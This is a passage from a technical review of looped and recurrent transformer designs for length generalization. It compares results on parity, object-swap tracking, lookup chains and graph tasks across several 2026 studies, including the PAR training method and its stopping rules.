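
Normalizing the hidden state after each update helps with the last requirement because it can shrink deviations. Labovich checked this on sudoku puzzles and found a spectral radius between 0.89 and 0.96 where normalized models had settled. Leaving the normalization out of the calculation at the same states raised the radius to between 4 and about 2,100. These figures come from five puzzles per model, and not every puzzle led to a settled state.

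### Running parity at 512 bits

One of Labovich's tasks is running parity, which the paper calls prefix sums, with a label at every position. Labovich trained single-layer looped models on 8,000 strings of 32 bits with at most 30 loops, and tested them on strings of 512 bits with 500 loops. Attention covered a window of only five positions, so information from the first bit of a 512-bit string needs at least 128 loops to reach the last.

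The table shows the percentage of strings with every parity correct, averaged over ten runs at the lowest learning rate. The normalized models use a gated unit from recurrent networks, which Labovich treats as a form of normalization.

| Where the input enters each loop | Normalized after each update | 32 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | no | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Nowhere | yes | 95.0 | 0.0 |
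| Only into the update | no | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Only into the update | yes | 100.0 | 92.9 |
| Into the state itself | no | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| Into the state itself | yes | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Models without reinjection scored zero at 512 bits in every configuration. Labovich's explanation is that their fixed points depend on the size of the hidden state, so those learned at 32 bits largely can't carry over to a longer string. In models where the input enters only the update, each loop carries the old state forward without scaling it down, so the update has to cancel any deviation. Without normalization, these models were almost perfect at 32 bits and failed completely at 512.

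Labovich describes the three requirements as necessary but not sufficient for success. Training was also sensitive to its settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, the best design in the table succeeded in only about three of ten runs, and the rest already failed at 32 bits.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) supports the point about reinjection with evidence from larger, untrained networks. Every design without reinjection was unstable, while most designs with it had stable fixed points. The position of the normalization layers also matters, since one arrangement was unstable even with reinjection.

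### How far the theory fits the addition results

Labovich's theory is consistent with Kuo and colleagues' view that stability alone doesn't make a model work on longer inputs. It may also explain why their runs differed so much. They add the input directly to the state, which doesn't shrink deviations in the old state, so the layers have to. They built on GPT-2, which normalizes before each part of a layer, not after it. If they kept that arrangement, the theory would predict a narrow stable region, where small differences between runs could matter a great deal.

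Neither study tested this explanation. Kuo and colleagues did not measure spectral radii or compare types of normalization, and all their looped models had reinjection. They list combining learned stopping with a more stable architecture as future work. Labovich always trained with varying loop counts, using the method of Bansal and colleagues, so we can't tell from the parity results whether a model with the right architecture would reach its fixed points when trained with a single loop count.

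A low flip rate is also weaker evidence than a fixed point, because a model's answer can stay the same while its hidden state keeps changing. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) found that predictions can get worse even when the direction of the hidden state settles. When language models trained with a fixed number of loops ran extra loops, the hidden state settled on a direction that the output layer had not received in training, and the prediction error rose from 2.92 to 4.06.

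## Tracking swapped objects with loops over depth and feedback along the sequence

Tracking five swapped objects is a harder test of a reusable update than parity or the carry in addition, because it has 120 states instead of two. A looped transformer can repeat its layers over the whole sequence, once per swap. Alternatively, a network can pass a state from each token to the next, as a recurrent network does. Two groups tested these designs on this task in 2026.

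### One loop per swap

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) trains looped transformers on a problem with five holders, who each start with a ball of a different colour. The input lists who has which ball and then gives 2 to 10 swaps. The model has to name the colour each holder ends up with, and the training data label only this final assignment.

The main model repeats a single transformer layer with vectors of 128 numbers. It runs one loop per swap, uses input reinjection and has about 240,000 weights. The maximum number of swaps rose gradually from 2 to 10 during training. The comparison model is an ordinary seven-layer transformer, which does about 7% more computation than the looped model on an average training problem.

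They also tested two input formats. One uses a single token for each swap, and the other uses a six-token sentence such as "Entity_0 and Entity_3 swapped balls." They ran each format with no positional encoding and with absolute sinusoidal encoding. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Guessing gets 0.8%.

| Model | Swap format | Positions | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
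|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | One token | None | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Looped | One token | Absolute | 100 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Looped | Sentence | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Looped | Sentence | Absolute | 100 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Seven separate layers | One token | None | 100 | 28.1 | 0.0 |

On 40 to 80 swaps, every model scored about zero.

Seven layers are enough to combine 128 swaps in pairs, so a lack of layers doesn't explain why the ordinary transformer failed. A larger transformer, with 12 layers and vectors of 256 numbers, did little better, scoring 38.1% on 11–19 swaps and zero on 20–40.

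The looped model's errors don't build up at a constant rate either. Its accuracy on problems with 11–19 swaps corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per swap. At that rate, it would solve about 82% of problems with 30 swaps, but it solved only 4.6% of problems with 20–40 swaps. Some part of the computation must therefore get worse as the list of swaps grows.

In the sentence format, the network must also work out which two holders belong to the same swap. Without positions, the tokens of different sentences are hard to keep apart, which probably explains why this model learned nothing even at the training lengths. Absolute positions solved that problem, but the model then worked only at those lengths. They hurt the one-token format too. A problem with 10 swaps has about 20 tokens, and in a problem with 15 swaps all five answer slots come after that, at positions that never occurred in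 training. The best results therefore depend on an input that already presents each operation as a separate symbol, which ordinary text doesn't do.

### Reusable positions, larger blocks and extra loops

Jung and colleagues also tried a periodic encoding, which keeps the sinusoidal formula but restarts the position numbers after every P swaps. With P = 2, the swaps alternate between two positions. This encoding reached 87.1% accuracy on 11–19 swaps with the one-layer block, slightly worse than no positional encoding. With a six-layer block, accuracy on 20–40 swaps was 27.3% for P = 2 and 19.3% with no positional encoding.

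Three runs per setting are too few to establish that difference. The runs without positions ranged from 10.8% to 29.4%, and two of the three runs with P = 2 fell inside that range. Familiar position numbers alone are also not enough, because the same model reached only 2.9% with P = 5.

Enlarging the shared block helped more. With four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, the looped model reached 99.4% on 11–19 swaps and 35.1% on 20–40. Adding layers to the block helped more than widening it. On 20–40 swaps, a four-layer block with vectors of 128 numbers (0.8 million weights) reached 23.1%, while a one-layer block with vectors of 512 numbers (3.7 million weights) reached 15.1%.

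One model with a two-layer block also did better with more loops than swaps. On 20–40 swaps, its accuracy was 20.0% with one loop per swap, 29.4% with 1.25 and 24.4% with three. If each loop applied exactly one swap, extra loops would not have helped. The gain suggests that the model applies less than one swap per loop on longer problems or corrects some mistakes in later loops. Wu and colleagues saw a similar timing drift in looped parity models. However, this test covers a single training run, and no number of loops raised accuracy on 40–80 swaps above 0.2%.

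A looped transformer that works through the swaps in order has to find the next swap in the full list on every loop. This search could be what fails on longer lists, but Jung and colleagues did not examine which swap their models process in each loop.

### Passing a state from token to token

Feedback along the sequence removes this search, because the next swap is always the current token. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, built a network on this principle. Despite its name, it doesn't repeat its layers over the same input. It divides them between an encoder, which processes all known tokens in parallel, and a decoder, which processes them one at a time:

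1. The encoder computes a vector e_t for each token, using that token and the earlier ones.
2. A merge step combines e_t with the decoder's final output for the previous token, s_{t−1}. It computes e_t + 0.1 · g_t ⊙ W s_{t−1}, where W is a learned matrix, ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and g_t is a gate, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The network normalizes s_{t−1} first.
3. The decoder layers process the result. They can attend to the last eight decoder positions and to the encoder's vectors for all tokens so far.
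4. The output s_t gives the prediction for this token and enters the merge step for the next one.

With four encoder and four decoder layers, each token passes through eight layers, but the state that reaches token 256 has passed through 1,024 decoder layers in sequence. The decoder uses the same weights for every token, so the network can apply the same update at any length.

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer with five ways of dividing eight layers. For parity, they trained on strings of 3 to 40 bits labeled with the final answer. For the swap task, they trained on sequences of 32 operations labeled with the state after every operation. Each operation either made one of the ten possible swaps or left the order unchanged. The table gives percent accuracy on the final answer, averaged over three runs.

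| Encoder + decoder layers | Parity, 256 bits | Swaps, 256 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 66.8 | 97.3 |
| 5 + 3 | 100 | 92.7 |
| 6 + 2 | 84.1 | 78.9 |
| 7 + 1 | 100 | about chance |
| 8 + 0 | 68.9 | about chance |
| Ordinary transformer | 50.1 | 0.85 |

The ordinary transformer reached 99.1% on 32 swap operations, so its collapse on longer sequences is a failure to generalize. Wang and colleagues' language model, which wrote out a trace and was trained on the same eleven operations, also fell to chance by 256 operations.

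The swap task benefited from a deeper decoder, while parity did not. This is plausible because updating the order of five objects takes more computation than flipping a bit, but moving layers to the decoder also makes the encoder shallower. All four versions with at least one decoder layer were perfect on parity at the training lengths, but some runs failed at 256 bits, where the 4 + 4 version had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points.

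At 512 operations, the best swap model got the final states right only 55.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 25.8 points. Its accuracy averaged over all positions was still 91.2%, because most errors came late in the sequence.

The kind of operation mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues drew the operations from all 120 rearrangements, every model stayed below 3%, even at the training length. Feedback also gave no clear benefit on 32-digit addition, where all models got 15–17% of the answer tokens right.

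These results don't show that feedback beats loops over depth. Zhang and colleagues trained on 32 operations and labelled every state, while Jung and colleagues trained on at most 10 swaps and labelled only the last state. Zhang and colleagues' models also had more than 100 times as many weights as Jung and colleagues' one-layer looped model. Neither group tested the other's design.

### Removing the feedback or using it less often

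Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by removing it and leaving the rest of the network nearly unchanged. With four encoder and four decoder layers, the version without feedback still reached 99.0% accuracy on 32 swap operations. Its accuracy fell to 7.3% at 48 operations and about 1% at 64, where the version with feedback was perfect. On parity, the version without feedback was at chance at 64 bits.

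The network can therefore fit the training lengths either by updating the state at each token or by using a parallel shortcut through its attention to earlier tokens. Training doesn't force the network to use the feedback, but the results on longer sequences show that it did.

A compromise is to update the feedback state once every four tokens, so that the decoder can process each chunk of four in parallel. With four decoder layers, parity accuracy at 64 bits was 99.0%, close to the 100% with feedback at every token. On swaps, accuracy fell from 100% with feedback at every token to 68.3% at 48 operations and 19.6% at 64. Parity accuracy at 64 bits fell to chance when the decoder had one layer or none.

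All four tokens in a chunk start from the same state, so the network has to work out the joint effect of up to four operations in parallel. This update is much harder to learn for five objects than for parity, because four operations can produce any of the 120 rearrangements of the objects, while four bits can only flip the parity or leave it unchanged.

But the chunked model learned the training length perfectly, so the difficulty of the update can't be the whole explanation. The version without feedback shows that a shortcut also works at 32 operations. When the feedback state is harder to use, training may settle on a mixture of feedback and the shortcut that works only near the training length. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

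### Recurrent networks as the reference point

Neither group trained a plain recurrent network on swaps. On parity, the new design only matches the recurrent networks of Delétang and colleagues, which were already perfect at up to 500 bits. The new design is itself a recurrent network whose update function is a transformer decoder, with an encoder that provides access to all earlier tokens.

The decoder has to process known tokens in order because its update is nonlinear. A linear recurrent network avoids this restriction. It gives each input symbol x its own matrix M_x and computes

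h_t = M_{x_t} h_{t−1}.

For five objects, h can be a list of five numbers that records which object is in which place, and each swap's matrix exchanges two entries of h. The network can multiply these matrices in pairs, much as the pairwise shortcut combines swaps, in about 8 rounds for 256 tokens. But here the architecture fixes how the pairs combine, and the matrices for individual swaps don't depend on the length of the input.

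Zhang and colleagues followed the swap task of a 2024 paper by Grazzi and colleagues, *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. An eigenvalue is the number by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the vector. A matrix M that performs a swap needs a negative eigenvalue because applying the same swap twice restores the old order, so M(Mh) = h for a state h. If the swap changes the state, then d = Mh − h is not zero, and Md = h − Mh = −d, so −1 is an eigenvalue of M.

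A linear network with eigenvalues only between 0 and 1 can keep information or let it fade, but it can't represent a swap exactly, because a swap has a negative eigenvalue. The sign flips in *PaTH Attention* provide negative eigenvalues. But allowing them doesn't ensure that training finds the right matrices, since the recurrent model GDN also allows them and generalized only partially on tasks of this kind.

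### A linear recurrence beside a transformer

*Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) runs a small linear recurrence alongside a transformer and adds the recurrence's state to the input of every layer. The recurrence depends only on the input tokens, so the network can compute all its states once, in parallel, before the transformer layers run. Mohri proves that with suitable weights the model can track five objects at any length, but the experiments on longer inputs test counting modulo 5 and addition instead.

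In the counting experiment, Mohri trained on sequences of 40 symbols and tested on up to 1,000. The new network stayed above 99% accuracy, while an ordinary transformer fell to the 20% expected from guessing. The comparison is weak because the transformer used learned position vectors, which were untrained beyond position 40. The linear network's few errors near length 1,000 came from rounding and disappeared with more precise arithmetic.

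This version of the recurrence uses only rotations, which it builds from weights with the Cayley transform. A weight a turns the state by 2·arctan(a). Counting modulo 5 needs a turn of 72 degrees, or a ≈ 0.73. A swap is a reflection, which a rotation can't express in the same number of dimensions. Mohri reports that a state with at least three dimensions can express the reflection as a rotation in a larger space.

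But the eigenvalue of −1 then becomes a half-turn, which the formula approaches as a grows but never reaches. With a = 100, each turn is about 1.1 degrees short, so after about 80 turns the state is a quarter-turn off, halfway between the two correct positions. Success at counting modulo 5 therefore doesn't show that the rotation version would learn swaps that work at any length. Mohri's framework allows other kinds of matrices, including ones that represent a swap directly.

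### Several updates per token

Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of loop in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*. Their model applies a shared block several times to each new observation and carries the resulting state to the next one without resetting it. They call this combination fast–slow because the state changes several times per observation. With only one update per observation, the model would be an ordinary recurrent network.

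In the nested bracket task, which had 30 bracket types, the model trained on strings of at most 40 symbols and had to name the bracket that would close the innermost open one. It still got about 80% of its predictions right at 100,000 symbols, on strings with a regular pattern that did not occur in training. A fine-tuned language model with four billion weights had dropped to about 50%, the level of chance, at 20,480 symbols.

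The effect of the extra updates is clearer on the mazes. The researchers trained on mazes of 19 × 19 cells and tested on 39 × 39, counting a path only if it was entirely correct. Accuracy was 30.6% with one update per observation, 61.2% with five and 67.3% with eight, and it didn't improve further with sixteen. Replacing the five shared updates with five layers that had separate weights gave 50.9%, and ten such layers gave 44.5%, so sharing the weights helped beyond the added depth.

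The pattern Takashiro and colleagues found agrees with the swap results, though they did not test permutations. More computation per operation helped both the looped models of Jung and colleagues and the decoders of Zhang and colleagues. None of the three studies shows how much computation a single swap needs.

### What the designs cost in parallelism

A longer input always adds work, but the designs differ in how much of that work must run in sequence. The table counts this for 256 operations, leaving out the few tokens that aren't operations. A layer application is one layer processing one token.

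| Design | Layers in sequence | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 8 layers | 8 | 2,048 |
| Looped, one layer, one loop per operation | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 encoder + 4 decoder layers, feedback at every token | 1,028 | 2,048 |
| The same, feedback every 4 tokens | 260 | 2,048 |
| 2 layers with a linear recurrence | 2, plus about 8 rounds of matrix products | 512, plus the matrix products |

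Loops over depth therefore still require a long chain of sequential steps, although each loop processes all positions at once, which suits the hardware. Token-level feedback requires no more layer applications than an ordinary transformer, but the decoder must process each sequence one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues suggest batching many independent sequences to make better use of the hardware.

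In a single training run on a CPU, their model trained 2.27 times as fast with four-token chunks as with feedback at every token, and more than four times as fast without feedback. The differences could be larger on hardware that does more work in parallel.

Feedback slows training and prompt reading because its hidden states aren't known in advance and have to be computed in order. It adds no waiting between tokens during generation, when every version already processes one token at a time. A scratchpad slows generation but allows parallel training, because its written states are known in advance.

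The linear recurrence keeps training parallel, but it restricts the update to a matrix chosen by the current token. Multiplying these matrices takes more computation as they grow, so Mohri keeps them between 4 × 4 and 32 × 32. In a 2026 conference talk on the same work, Mohri reports that the parallel method became faster than a sequential recurrent network at 512 tokens.

For nonlinear feedback, Zhang and colleagues propose starting with large chunks to save time and shrinking them to single tokens later in training. They trained a model from scratch for each chunk size, so they don't know whether a model that first learns a shortcut would switch to the step-by-step update.

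## Training each loop to hold a known intermediate state

The looped models of Jung and colleagues had to learn what each loop should do from the final order alone, and the best of them solved only about a third of problems with 20 to 40 swaps. Wang and colleagues instead train the model so that, after loop k, it outputs the state after the first k operations. Their method, Progress-Aligned Recurrence (PAR), also keeps the hidden state at a constant size. They trained a language model this way on at most 32 swaps, and on average it solved more than 95% of problems with 512 swaps.

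### Eight layers of a language model as a loop

PAR starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the pretrained model with 24 layers that Wang and colleagues also trained to write out traces. Layers 1–8, the prelude, process the prompt once. Layers 9–16, the core, form the loop. Layers 17–24, the coda, can turn the hidden state after any loop into an answer. If e is the prelude's output and s_0 = e, loop k computes

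s_k = C(W[e; s_{k−1}]),

where C is the core, [e; s_{k−1}] joins each token's two vectors end to end, and the matrix W brings the result back to the length of one vector. Using e in every loop is a form of input reinjection. At the start, W ignores e and passes s_{k−1} on unchanged, so with one loop the new model computes exactly what the original 24-layer network did. Training then adjusts all the weights.

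With one loop per operation, a problem with 512 swaps runs through 8 + 512 × 8 + 8 = 4,112 layers in sequence.

### One target per loop

The prompt lists the contents of five boxes and the operations, then asks what one box contains at the end. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D and E, and the question is about box 1. The table shows three swaps, with the targets under PAR and two alternatives.

| Loop | Boxes swapped | Order afterwards | PAR | Final answer at every loop | Final answer at the last loop |
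|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE | B | E | none |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE | B | E | none |
| 3 | 1 and 5 | ECADB | E | E | E |

Every label concerns box 1, but the model must also track the other boxes, because the E that loop 3 must output is still in box 5 after loop 2. If every loop were instead trained on the final answer, loop 1 would have to output E, which depends on a swap that a step-by-step solution has not yet reached. A model could do this only by solving the whole problem in loop 1.

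If a problem has d operations and z_j is the right answer after the first j, the loss is

L = Σ_k CE(Q(s_k), z_min(k, d)).

Q is the coda, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The sum covers only the last eight loops because training passes gradients back through only those. By default, the model runs exactly d loops in training, so a 32-swap problem trains loops 25 to 32, and shorter problems train the earlier ones.

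### Keeping the state the same size

A small change in the size of the hidden state can become a large one over many loops. If each loop made the state 1% larger, it would grow by 17% over 16 loops and to almost 13 times its original size over 256. The core would then receive inputs on a scale that never occurred in training. Norm anchoring prevents this by rescaling each token's vector after every loop:

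s_k ← s_k · rms(s_1) / rms(s_k).

The rms, or root mean square, of a state is the square root of the average of its squared entries. If it is 2 after the first loop and 3 after the fifth, the rescaling multiplies the fifth state by 2/3. This corrects the state's size but not its direction, so other errors can still build up.

### Results at up to 512 swaps

The main test is the swap task of Zhang and colleagues, where a sequence counts as solved only if the model gets all five boxes right. Over six runs, PAR solved an average of 99.5% of sequences with 256 swaps and 95.5% of those with 512. The standard deviation at 512 swaps was 11.0 points, which is possible with that mean only if one run scored about 73% and the other five scored close to 100%.

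Zhang and colleagues' network, which feeds its state back from token to token, scored 55.7% at 512 swaps. However, Wang and colleagues copied this figure from the earlier paper, and the network differs from PAR in more than its training targets. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 26 to 29 million weights from scratch, while PAR started from a pretrained model almost 20 times as large. The baseline that wrote out its trace did use the same pretrained model as PAR, and it scored at chance.

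### Removing one part at a time

For the ablations, models trained on sequences of up to 16 rearrangements of the five boxes and were asked about a single box, so guessing gets 20%. Wang and colleagues tested up to 256 operations, with one loop per operation. They measure a model's reach by dividing the first length at which accuracy falls below 60%, halfway between guessing and perfect, by the longest training length, so the highest value they could measure is 16. Where the table has several figures, each is from a separate run.

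| Target in training | Norm anchoring | Loops in training | Reach | Accuracy at 256 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after k operations (PAR) | yes | one per operation | 16, 16, 16 | 100, 100, 99 |
| State after k operations | no | one per operation | 1.81 | 20 |
| Final answer at the last loop | yes | one per operation | below 4, below 1, 8 | 26, 19, 36 |
| Final answer at the last loop | no | one per operation | 1.48 | 15 |
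| Final answer at every loop | yes | random number | 2.14, 1.99 | 21, 21 |

Without anchoring, the reach fell to about 1.8 (the paper's abstract gives the looser bound of 2.2). With final-answer targets, the reach was at most 8, which only one run achieved. Another run had a reach below 1, meaning it failed even within the training lengths. Neither intermediate targets nor anchoring was enough alone on this task, although each version without anchoring was run only once.

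On other tasks, looped transformers may learn to take one step per loop without intermediate labels. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained them to follow a permutation from one element to the next, with only the final answers as labels. In most runs, the models took about one step per loop when they had enough loops, and activation patching showed that they used the intermediate states.

### Two earlier recipes

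The version with intermediate targets but no anchoring follows *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026), which looped the middle 12 layers of an instruction-tuned version of the same model and trained it on chains of lookups. For example, a table might map Ben to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, and the question is which name is three steps from Ben. At first, training used the correct name after each loop as a label, but for the last 1,000 steps it used only the final answer. The model still had the right intermediate name in 625 of 640 cases, so the intermediate labels were no longer necessary once it had learned the step.

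Shapiro trained four versions on chains of up to 4, 6, 8 and 12 steps. All four stayed above about 71% accuracy up to 1.44 to 1.50 times their training length. The version trained on up to 12 steps scored 97.7% on 12-step chains, 70.3% on 18-step chains and 10.9% on 22-step chains. When Wang and colleagues trained on lookup chains of up to 8 steps, PAR reached 6 times that length, compared with 1.78 times without anchoring.

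Shapiro also compared the looped model with one that wrote out its steps, after training both on problems of up to 8 steps. The model that wrote out its steps solved 127 of 128 problems with 10 steps, 13 with 11 and none with 12 or more. Shapiro suggests that a small model could not keep the longer text coherent. But in the timing test, the output limit was fixed and the median output was 96 tokens at every depth, so the limit may have cut off the longer traces.

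Hung-Hsuan Chen uses "intermediate supervision" for something different in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, namely training on the final answer at every loop. The task is to decide whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. A mask on attention lets each loop pass information along only one edge, so after one loop the model can't know whether two nodes 12 edges apart are connected. Chen's loss for T loops is

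L(α) = (1 − α) CE(ŷ_T, y) + (α/T) Σ_t CE(ŷ_t, y),

where ŷ_t is the answer after loop t and y is the right one. With α = 0, only the last loop counts.

After training on paths of up to 5 edges, models with α = 0 scored 84% on paths of 10 edges. With α = 0.1, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. These models also scored about 69% on 12-edge paths after a single loop, when no correct method could beat 50%. Chen attributes this to guessing from features such as how densely connected the graph is, a shortcut in the usual machine-learning sense.

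The results agree with PAR's, since training every loop to give the final answer also worked badly for swaps. Wang and colleagues call this Chen's recipe, although Chen argues against it. The ablations in the table don't include Chen's preferred method, which trains only on the last loop and uses a random number of loops, at least as many as the path has edges.

### A model that already solves short problems

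Intermediate targets specify what each loop must output but not how the network must compute it. This mattered in an experiment on a related task, in which every operation moves three objects in a circle. PAR reached 16 times the training length in both runs that started from the pretrained language model. When Wang and colleagues instead started PAR from a 24-layer network they had already trained to solve up to 16 operations in one pass, it reached only about 1.4 times the training length.

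Wang and colleagues conclude that the model kept its one-pass solution and never learned a step that it could repeat. For example, the first pass could work out the state after every operation, and loop k could then just look up the k-th result. This would match every training label but fail once the list became too long for the first pass. They did not inspect the model's hidden states, so this mechanism is a guess.

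The one-pass solution may not be a shortcut in the strict sense either, because 24 layers are enough to apply 16 operations one at a time. But it has the same weakness as a shortcut, since its number of layers doesn't grow with the input. Once such a solution fits the training data, little error is left to push the weights toward another one. Even when only the prelude was transferred from the one-pass network, one of two runs failed to extend to longer inputs.

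### Learning from final answers alone

Like training with a scratchpad, PAR needs labels for the intermediate states. Prefix self-distillation gets them from the model itself. The first two swaps of a three-swap problem form a valid problem of their own, and its final answer is the right target for loop 2. Training therefore works as follows:

1. A teacher, which is either the current model or a running average of its recent weights, reads the problem cut off after k operations and answers it with k loops.
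2. The model reads the whole problem, and training pushes its answer after loop k toward the teacher's.
3. At the last loop, training uses the true final answer.

Short problems have known correct answers, so the teacher can learn those first and then supply targets for longer ones. Unlike self-training on ever longer problems, this method stays within the training lengths. But it requires problems that remain meaningful when cut short.

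On the single-box task, the best configuration scored 85% at 256 operations. The other methods that Wang and colleagues tested at that length with only final-answer labels scored at most 36%. The method's results depend on the choice of teacher. Three of five configurations reached about 16 times the training length, and the other two reached 2.6 and 5.6 times.

On the full swap task, the models partly worked at 256 swaps but were close to guessing at 512. Because the failure was sudden, Wang and colleagues suspected that token positions were the cause. In a longer prompt, the question is farther from the early swaps. Positional stretch imitates this during a short extra training stage by multiplying every position number by a random factor, which can be as high as 8 by the end of the stage. The test uses ordinary positions. The table gives the percentage of sequences with all five boxes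 right, for four models before and after the extra training.

| Model | 256 swaps, before | 256 swaps, after | 512 swaps, before | 512 swaps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 0.4 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 5.5 | 99.7 |
| 4 | 30.9 | 86.2 | 1.2 | 65.5 |

The gains are large but uneven, and model 1 still fails at 512 swaps. Stretching the positions didn't help models that lacked a reusable step. With stretched positions, a network without loops and a looped network trained on random loop counts and final answers were both still at chance by 48 operations. PAR models trained on true intermediate states reached 512 swaps without stretched positions.

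### Deciding when the answer is ready

PAR's answers are right at loop d, but accuracy falls quickly after that, dropping to almost zero within a few extra loops at 512 swaps, so the model needs a way to stop at the right loop. Wang and colleagues train the existing output layer to also output Yes if the model has processed all the operations and No otherwise. This adds no weights, and training never runs a loop past the last operation.

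The stopping rule selects the first loop where the probability of Yes is above 0.5 and is also above 0.5 in at least six of the eight loops starting there. The model runs all eight loops to confirm the signal, then returns the answer from the first. Suppose a 20-swap problem produces one stray Yes at loop 12 and a steady Yes from loop 20. A rule that stops at the first Yes would return the state after 12 swaps, while the "6 of 8" rule would select loop 20. If the probability dipped below 0.5 briefly at loop 23, a rule that required eight in a row would restart its count and might read the answer too late.

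Accuracy at 512 swaps was 92.9% with the "6 of 8" rule, 90.3% with eight in a row and 77.8% with a single Yes. Running exactly the right number of loops gave 93.2%. These models were trained with the completion signal, unlike the ones that scored 95.5%. Five of the six runs got at least 98% with the "6 of 8" rule. The sixth got 59.9%, the same as with the correct number of loops, so its errors came from tracking the swaps, not from stopping. Wang and colleagues compared the three rules on these same runs, so the chosen rule may look slightly better than it would on new ones.

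Shapiro had less success with a learned stopping rule. A small layer, added after the looped model was frozen, chose the number of loops for lookup chains. It chose correctly on 70 of 768 problems (9%), although the model was right on 98.8% when it ran the correct number of loops. The task is easier for PAR's rule, which only has to detect after each loop whether any operations are left. PAR's rule is also trained together with the loop. When Wang and colleagues instead added the signal to a finished model by further training, it faded within two loops, and the confirmation window no longer worked.

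### Training on loops past the end

A model that kept its answer in later loops wouldn't need a precise stopping rule. Wang and colleagues tried to teach this by adding extra training loops with the final state as the target. The models stayed accurate at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell below 1% at 512 swaps. The proposed explanation is that the shared layers had to change the state before the last operation and preserve it afterwards, and these demands compete.

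Other experiments found no such harm. Kuo and colleagues made looped addition models more consistent by varying the number of loops around the input length. But they labelled only the final answer, so no loop had to output a partial result. They also tested only up to about three times the training length, so they would have missed a failure that appears at 16 times.

In Chen's graph task, training always used at least as many loops as the path had edges, and the models stayed accurate for up to 20 loops. Extra loops are safer in this task because a node stays reached once the search has reached it. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for an idealized model that decides whether the nodes of a graph are connected. The model gives the right answer over a range of loop counts, which has no upper limit if the graph is connected.

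Differences between tasks can't fully explain the disagreement, because PAR's own results conflict. In a variant called PAR-hold, the number of loops is random, and any loop past the last operation has the final state as its target. On the single-box task, PAR-hold reached 16 and 12 times the training length in two runs. On full swaps, with positional stretch, it averaged 76.9% accuracy at 512, with a standard deviation of 38 points, which is worse and less reliable than the default but far from the collapse below 1%. On lookup chains, it did better than the default, with 94% accuracy at 64 steps after training on up to 8.

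The lookup result also casts doubt on the idea of competing demands. A lookup table always has a next step, and when Shapiro's model ran past the answer, 93% of the extra states were the next name in the chain and only 1 of 384 repeated the answer. Holding the answer should therefore be hardest on this task, yet PAR-hold did best there. With swaps, the single rule "apply the next swap if there is one" could meet both demands. Wang and colleagues don't explain why one form of training past the end collapsed and the other didn't, and they don't report a test that changes only the number of extra loops.

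### Larger models and less regular tasks

PAR became much less reliable on larger models. At 256 operations on the single-box task, mean accuracy over three runs was 71.7% for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, 57.8% with 3 billion and 80.7% with 7 billion. The best run scored 100% at every size, but the standard deviations were 33 to 43 percentage points. The mean, standard deviation and best score for the 1.5-billion model imply that its other two runs scored about 93% and 23%, so one of them had learned almost nothing that extends to longer inputs. On the newer Qwen3 models, mean accuracy was at most 53%. Wang and colleagues don't know what causes the variation.

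The method also needs a problem that breaks down into a known sequence of steps. Graph reachability doesn't break down this way, because a search spreads from a node in all directions at once, and nothing corresponds to the answer after the first k operations. On a version of Chen's task with up to 5 edges in training, PAR reached 2.6 times the training length, which was worse than training with the same targets without anchoring (3.45) or with final answers at the last loop (3.3). PAR-hold always gave the more common answer.

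All of PAR's tasks are synthetic or follow a template. The task closest to ordinary language describes swaps in sentences. After training on up to 16 swaps, PAR-hold with positional stretch scored 94–96% at 32 swaps and 79% at 64, compared with 17% for guessing.

Written solutions can supply intermediate targets for less regular problems. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) use them for grade-school maths in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. They insert six blocks of 25 placeholder tokens between the question and the answer, loop a whole language model with 3 billion weights over them, and train each block to match one step of a written solution. The looped model answered 70.0% of test questions correctly, compared with 71.5% for a model that wrote out its steps, and the looped model's reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast.

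This method gives all six blocks their targets after the last loop, whereas PAR assigns a step to each loop. Giving the targets at the end worked slightly better than giving them after each loop (68.2%). In a variant that used a second network to read the blocks during training, targets after each loop worked better (69.9%) than targets at the end (68.4%). Using intermediate targets mattered more than when they were given, since accuracy without them was 63.3%. Fan, Svete and Lee fixed both the number of blocks and the number of loops at six, enough for 99% of the problems, so their main tests don't show whether such a model could solve problems with more steps than it trained on.

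## What looped transformers compute beyond their training lengths

PAR specifies what every loop must output, but most looped transformers train on the final answer alone, so it is unclear how they reach it and why they fail beyond some input length. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines the hidden states of two such models on inputs longer than those in training. One keeps the running state in a fixed place, while the other moves it along the sequence.

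### Two looped models

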